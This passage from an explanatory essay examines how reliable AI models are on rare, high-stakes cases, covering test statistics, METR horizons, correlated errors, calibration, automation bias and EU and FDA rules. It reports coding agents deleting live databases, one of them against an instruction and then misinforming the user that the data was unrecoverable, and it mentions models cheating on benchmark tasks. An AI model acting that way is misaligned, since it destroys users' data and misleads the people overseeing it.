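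Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent, Claude Code, to remove the duplicates. He also gave it the old list. The agent loaded the list and had Terraform delete everything on it. That would have been reasonable if the list had contained only the duplicates, but it now described the live site. Terraform deleted the database, which held nearly two million course answers, and its automatic backups. Amazon found another copy and restored the data about a day later.

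The agent made a reasoning mistake, because it had replaced the list and did not consider what that changed. Swapping the list halfway through a clean-up is uncommon, even though moving to a new computer is common. Grigorev blamed himself for relying too much on the agent, since he had let it carry out the deletion without reviewing it. He afterwards ran such commands himself and set up separate backups.

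In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit when it deleted his live database. He had told it not to change anything without permission. The agent wrote that it had seen empty results and panicked. Empty results are common in programming, so if that account is right, the agent misread a routine event. But a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and this agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not recover the data.

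The two incidents are evidence of how much damage one mistake can do when a coding agent has access to a live system. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, so that an agent working on a test version could no longer delete customers' data by mistake. The incidents are almost no evidence of the error rate, because developers use coding agents so often.

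## What high-stakes deployment has to allow for

An organisation that wants to rely on a model to read scans or check designs needs to know how often the model will be wrong and on which cases. Usually it has only an average error rate. Suppose that 99% of a system's cases are common and 1% are rare, and that it gets 0.1% of the common cases and 20% of the rare ones wrong. In 100,000 cases, it makes 99 errors on common cases and 200 on rare ones. Its accuracy is 99.7%, but two thirds of its errors are on the rare 1% of cases.

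Other systems could have the same accuracy and handle rare cases very differently:

| System | Errors in 99,000 common cases | Errors in 1,000 rare cases | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 99 | 200 | 99.7% |
| B | 297 | 3 | 99.7% |
| C | 0 | 300 | 99.7% |

If an error on a rare case does ten times as much harm as one on a common case, rare cases account for 95% of the harm from system A but only 9% of the harm from system B. Removing every common error from system A would raise its accuracy to 99.8% but leave all 200 rare errors in place. A hospital or engineering firm therefore needs a separate error rate for each kind of case where a mistake would cause serious harm, and it has to identify those kinds before testing.

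### How many tests are enough

Even a perfect test result leaves some doubt. If a system fails with probability $p$, the chance that it passes $n$ independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5% when

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

After $n$ trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if there is one failure.

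Those trials must all be rare cases. If rare cases are 1% of the total, a tester who takes cases as they come needs 3 million to include 30,000 rare ones. At 1,000 cases a day, that takes more than eight years, and the model will have been replaced by then. Searching archives for rare cases is much faster, but it finds only the ones that somebody recognised. Patients whose rare disease went undiagnosed are filed under something else, and theirs may be the hardest cases.

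Repeating a test adds little evidence about how a model will do on other tasks, because runs of the same task are not independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With results like these, 300 runs on each of 100 tasks provide an amount of evidence much closer to 100 independent trials than to 30,000.

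The bound also holds only if the test cases resemble the ones the system will handle in use. A new version of the model, a change in the harness or a different group of patients can make the old trials irrelevant.

### Half the time and four times in five

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, has measured how much shorter a model's tasks must be if it has to succeed more often. It times skilled people on software tasks and runs each model six times on each task. Then it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time $t$ a person needs:

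$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/t_{50})^{\beta}}$$

Here $t_{50}$, the model's 50% horizon, is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve reaches 80%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons, taken from METR's data file in October 2026.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 95% interval for the 80% horizon |
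|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 21–105 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 24–109 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 27–170 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 52–159 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 1.6–6.7 hours |

The 80% horizon is only a quarter to a tenth as long as the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 has almost twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, although the intervals overlap too much to be sure of the order. Someone choosing a model for unsupervised work could easily pick the wrong one by looking at the 50% horizon.

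Even an 80% success rate is low for dangerous work. If METR's curve for Claude Mythos Preview held up to 99%, the model would reach that success rate only on tasks that take a person about three and a half minutes or less. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result. This figure is therefore only a rough indication of how quickly the permitted task length shrinks as the required success rate rises.

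The published figures are uncertain too. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gave Opus 4.5's 80% horizon as 27 minutes. The current figure for the same model is 49 minutes because it comes from a larger set of tasks. METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, and its last logged update was in May 2026, so the strongest models of late 2026 are missing. Metavert adds that METR's reviewers judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR endorsed neither figure.

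METR's tasks are also well specified, and most are scored automatically. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks and when a grader judges the work as a whole. A treatment plan is messier than any of these tasks, so the time horizon measured on software tasks probably overstates how long a model could work on one unsupervised.

### An independent verifier

A verifier rejects wrong answers before anyone acts on them. If a model is wrong on 20% of rare cases and the verifier misses 5% of the wrong answers, a wrong answer gets through in 1% of cases. In another 19% of cases, the verifier rejects the answer and somebody still has to deal with the case. A verifier therefore replaces most errors with delays, which is worthwhile when designing a bridge but may not be in an emergency department.

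Proof checkers miss almost no errors because the statement they check is complete. In other fields, a program can usually check only part of an answer. Hospital software, for example, can reject a dose above the legal maximum but cannot check whether the patient should be taking the drug.

Legal citations have the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without web access on 1,042 questions. Only about half of the laws and rulings the models cited in written answers were correct. The others either did not exist or were the wrong ones for the question. A simple search would expose an invented law but not a real one that has nothing to do with the case.

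When no program can check a model's answers, developers often use a second language model. This works only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Models acting as judges therefore marked some wrong answers as right when they would have given the same answers themselves. They overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated stronger ones.

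When two models tend to fail on the same rare cases, using one to check the other can let through many more wrong answers. Suppose each model gets 20% of rare cases wrong and the second approves any answer it agrees with. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 4% of cases and they give the same wrong answer in about 1.3%. If both fail on the same cases and give the same wrong answer in 60% of them, the second model approves a wrong answer in 12% of all rare cases.

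### Letting the model decline

A system can also pass a case to a person when the model is not confident enough. This requires calibration, which is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Testers put the answers into groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sqrt{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,(\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b)^2}$$

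where $n_b$ of the $N$ answers are in group $b$. A model that is 90% confident about everything and right 40% of the time has an error of 50 percentage points.

The published results for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions in more than a hundred subjects, include this figure next to accuracy. The results below come from *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a consortium of contributors.

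| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% |

GPT-5 was clearly better than the older models but still far too confident. The newest of these models dates from August 2025, so the table is evidence of a problem and of improvement, but it doesn't measure how large the problem is now.

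The exam also exaggerates overconfidence, because its makers accepted a question only if leading models failed it. A perfectly calibrated model that is 90% sure of each of 1,000 answers will get about 100 wrong. On a test of only those 100 questions, its calibration error would be 90%. This affects GPT-5 less than GPT-4o, because GPT-5 came out after the makers had chosen the questions, but questions that mislead several models are likely to mislead the next one too.

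Good calibration on average is not enough either. If System A stated 99.7% confidence on every case, it would be perfectly calibrated overall, but it is right on only 80% of the rare cases. Stating 80% confidence on every rare case would correct the overconfidence, but it would not help anyone find the 200 wrong answers among the 1,000 rare cases.

Confidence is useful only if it is lower when the answer is wrong. Suppose system A refers to a doctor the 250 of its 1,000 rare cases in which it is least confident. If these include 150 of the 200 errors, the error rate on the other 750 falls from 20% to 6.7%. If system A is equally confident when right and wrong, the referred cases are in effect a random sample, and the error rate stays at 20%. Confidence would not have flagged the wrong moves that Bhatia's puzzle solver made on the easy boards, because the solver was highly confident of them.

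Developers may find it hard to reduce confident errors while standard grading methods reward guessing. A buyer can at least ask for the model's error rate on rare cases alone, counting only the answers it gives with high confidence.

### Asking several models

Taking a vote among models is popular because it works well when their errors are independent. The 15 models that Manrique and colleagues tested answered about 75% of the multiple-choice questions correctly on average. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right on about 98% of the questions. The actual majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

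For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, so the knowledge was usually available, but the vote did not reliably select it. When models answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. That figure may be too high if it includes questions that only one or two models missed, because a single wrong answer would count as full agreement. The vote also gave the weakest models as much weight as the best, so a vote among the top four might have been more accurate.

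Some of the errors the models shared had a common cause outside the models. A few questions depended on a document that the prompt left out, and adding more votes cannot supply it. Another question concerned a ruling too recent to be in the training data. Models also tended to miss questions where the answer was "none of the above", as they did in the altered medical exams.

Forecasting gives a cleaner measure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 forecasts. The average correlation between two models was 0.77, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. Among people it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. If $n$ equally good forecasters have errors with correlation $\rho$, their average is worth as much as

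$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth 2.1.

Newer models may not make more diverse errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. We would partly expect this if better models no longer make simple mistakes and mostly fail on questions that mislead all of them. Even so, a vote among models corrects fewer errors than their separate accuracies suggest, and unanimous agreement on a rare case is weak evidence that the answer is right.

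Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. If two models give different answers, at least one is wrong, so a system can send the case to a person. This catches only the errors that the models don't share.

Shared errors can also do harm across organisations that never consult each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Random, independent rankings would have left out only about 0.3%. The firms all advertised the job in the same words, and some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuited to it, so not all of the exclusions were errors. But if one model misjudges an applicant because of an unusual career, the others are likely to do the same.

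### Human review

Many organisations rely on a person to approve what a model proposes. The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

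| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group missed more than half of the planted errors. If doctors missed the same share of errors in system A's rare cases, about 109 of the 200 would remain. The experiment used a simulated product and a far higher error rate than a hospital would accept, so it can't establish the miss rate in practice. A lower error rate might make the bias worse, because a reviewer who checks 50 of system A's answers a day would see an error only about once in seven working days and could come to see checking as a waste of time.

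Training people to use AI does not remove the problem. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) designed a trial in which doctors could choose whether to consult GPT-4o on written cases. According to NEJM Clinician, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and about 70% consulted the model. Those who received suggestions with deliberate, clinically important errors scored significantly lower than those who received correct ones.

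*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people checking a model's answer also defer to it more when it is harder to check. If so, human review is weakest on the rare and open-ended cases that need it most. The paper also reports that adding an explanation does not reliably help and sometimes makes people trust a wrong recommendation more.

Some evidence suggests, however, that doctors do not simply copy a chatbot's assessments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where researchers looked for signs of such copying. The notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help were practically indistinguishable from those of doctors who worked without it. But the doctors may have paid the chatbot little attention, and the comparison does not show what they did when it was wrong.

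Better design can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious errors in three of them. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's score on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating of three models from different families. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the test score and the traffic light. The light also depends on models whose errors are correlated, so it could turn green when all of them are wrong.

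A hospital could have doctors record their own diagnosis before they see the model's, or occasionally insert known errors to measure what share of them reviewers catch. It should not estimate how many errors two safeguards miss together by multiplying their separate miss rates. If an automatic check misses 10% of errors and a reviewer misses 50%, together they would miss 5% if their misses were unrelated. But the errors that pass the check are probably more plausible, and the reviewer knows the answer has already passed, so the combined rate is probably higher.

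### Staying within tested conditions

The last safeguard is to use a model only on the kinds of cases that testers have covered. For instance, a dosing tool might accept only adults with normal kidney function, and a design tool might accept only steel beams up to a certain span. The test results apply within those limits, and the model isn't given untested cases where it might fail.

Cases outside the limits can be hard to recognise. A program can check an age or a span, but a patient's kidney disease may be undiagnosed, and a rare disease with ordinary symptoms can look like a common one until someone identifies it.

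An imperfect filter is still valuable. If it sends people 90% of the rare cases and, by mistake, 5% of the common ones, system A keeps 100 rare cases and gets about 20 of them wrong. Its total errors fall from 299 to about 114. But people have to handle 5,850 of the 100,000 cases, including 4,950 common ones that the system would almost always have got right.

Broad subject areas are too coarse a basis for deciding where to use a model. The 15 models in the Colombian study averaged 81% on labour law and 71% on procedural and administrative law. Limiting them to labour law would have prevented some errors, but not those caused by a missing document or a recent ruling, which can occur in any field. Rules about what information a model must be given may work better than rules about the topic.

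Organisations can limit the possible damage as well as the cases, as Replit did when it separated test databases from live ones.

### Should models act alone where errors are grave?

Some people conclude that failures on rare and simple cases rule out autonomous use wherever a mistake could kill someone or send them to prison. They can point out that nobody has run enough clean trials on rare cases to bound the failure rate, and that the usual safeguards weaken on the same cases. A fault in a widely used model can also affect every hospital that uses it at once, whereas a careless doctor harms only their own patients. Manrique and colleagues take this view of autonomous use in Colombian law, where they think current models need expert supervision.

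Supporters of a permanent ban, however, would need evidence that the failure rate on grave cases is too high and that no affordable check can detect the failures. They would also have to account for the harm of going without the model. Where no specialist is available, a system that is wrong on 20% of rare cases may be better than a doctor who has never heard of the disease.

Others therefore compare models with people on the same cases. This is the right comparison for a patient, who has no infallible alternative to either. Doctors also do badly on many of the tests where models fail. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which a model alone scored 16 percentage points higher on written cases than doctors who used conventional resources.

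For the comparison to be fair, the people and the model need the same information, and the people should be those who would otherwise do the work, with their usual tools and colleagues. The results must separate rare from common cases, since a model with system C's pattern of errors could beat doctors on average. Researchers would need about 1,100 rare cases for each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 25% and a 20% error rate. They would also have to weigh the errors by harm, because a doctor's mistakes may be more frequent but easier for a colleague to notice.

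A third group expects newer models to remove the problem. Progress has been fast, with the 80% horizon rising from 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview in about five months. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR published the 3.1-hour figure before the survey closed. The median expert gave even odds that a model would succeed on 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2030, while superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, said 2028.

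But grave decisions need more than 80% reliability. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate. If a model's 99% horizon started at three and a half minutes and doubled every 129 days, the rate that Metavert gives for the 50% horizon, it would reach eight hours in about two and a half years. This calculation extends both the curve and the trend well beyond the data, so it is not a sound basis for planning, but it illustrates that even fast progress could leave a long wait. A 1% failure rate would still be unacceptable for many uses.

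Supporters of this view would need to test successive models on the same private set of rare cases and show that errors on them fall at least as fast as errors on common cases. Higher average scores are not enough, since Kelly and colleagues found that a model can score well on single tries and still be inconsistent. Repeated successes on old questions are not enough either, because developers may have corrected the model's answers to those questions one by one.

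Comparing models with people is the best of the three standards, because it would allow autonomous use where a model compares well enough and forbid it elsewhere. For most high-stakes decisions, the evidence needed to apply this standard doesn't exist yet. Until it does, the case for caution is strongest where an error is irreversible and no independent check is available, and much weaker where a program can easily reject a bad answer.

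### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that screen job applicants, sort emergency patients by urgency or help judges to interpret the law. The high-risk category does not include a lawyer's research tool. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, though the Act gives no minimum figure, and to perform consistently throughout their lives. The maker must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. Under Article 13, the instructions must also include, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people, which could show what an average like system A's hides if the maker chooses the right groups.

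Article 14 of the Act requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may achieve little, since the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' study showed this bias even after a 20-hour course.

These duties don't apply yet, because an amending law postponed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as lifts. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July.

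In the United States, the maker of software that counts as a medical device may need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling it, depending on the risk. The FDA can also approve a plan for later changes in advance, so updates that follow the plan don't each need a new review. This matters for language models because developers replace them every few months.

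A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images, and the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, rather than relying primarily on the software. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify. The exemption rests on the idea that a doctor who can read the reasons will notice when they are wrong. That is less likely when the model has invented a plausible reason, as GPT-5 sometimes did in the tests of atypical cases.
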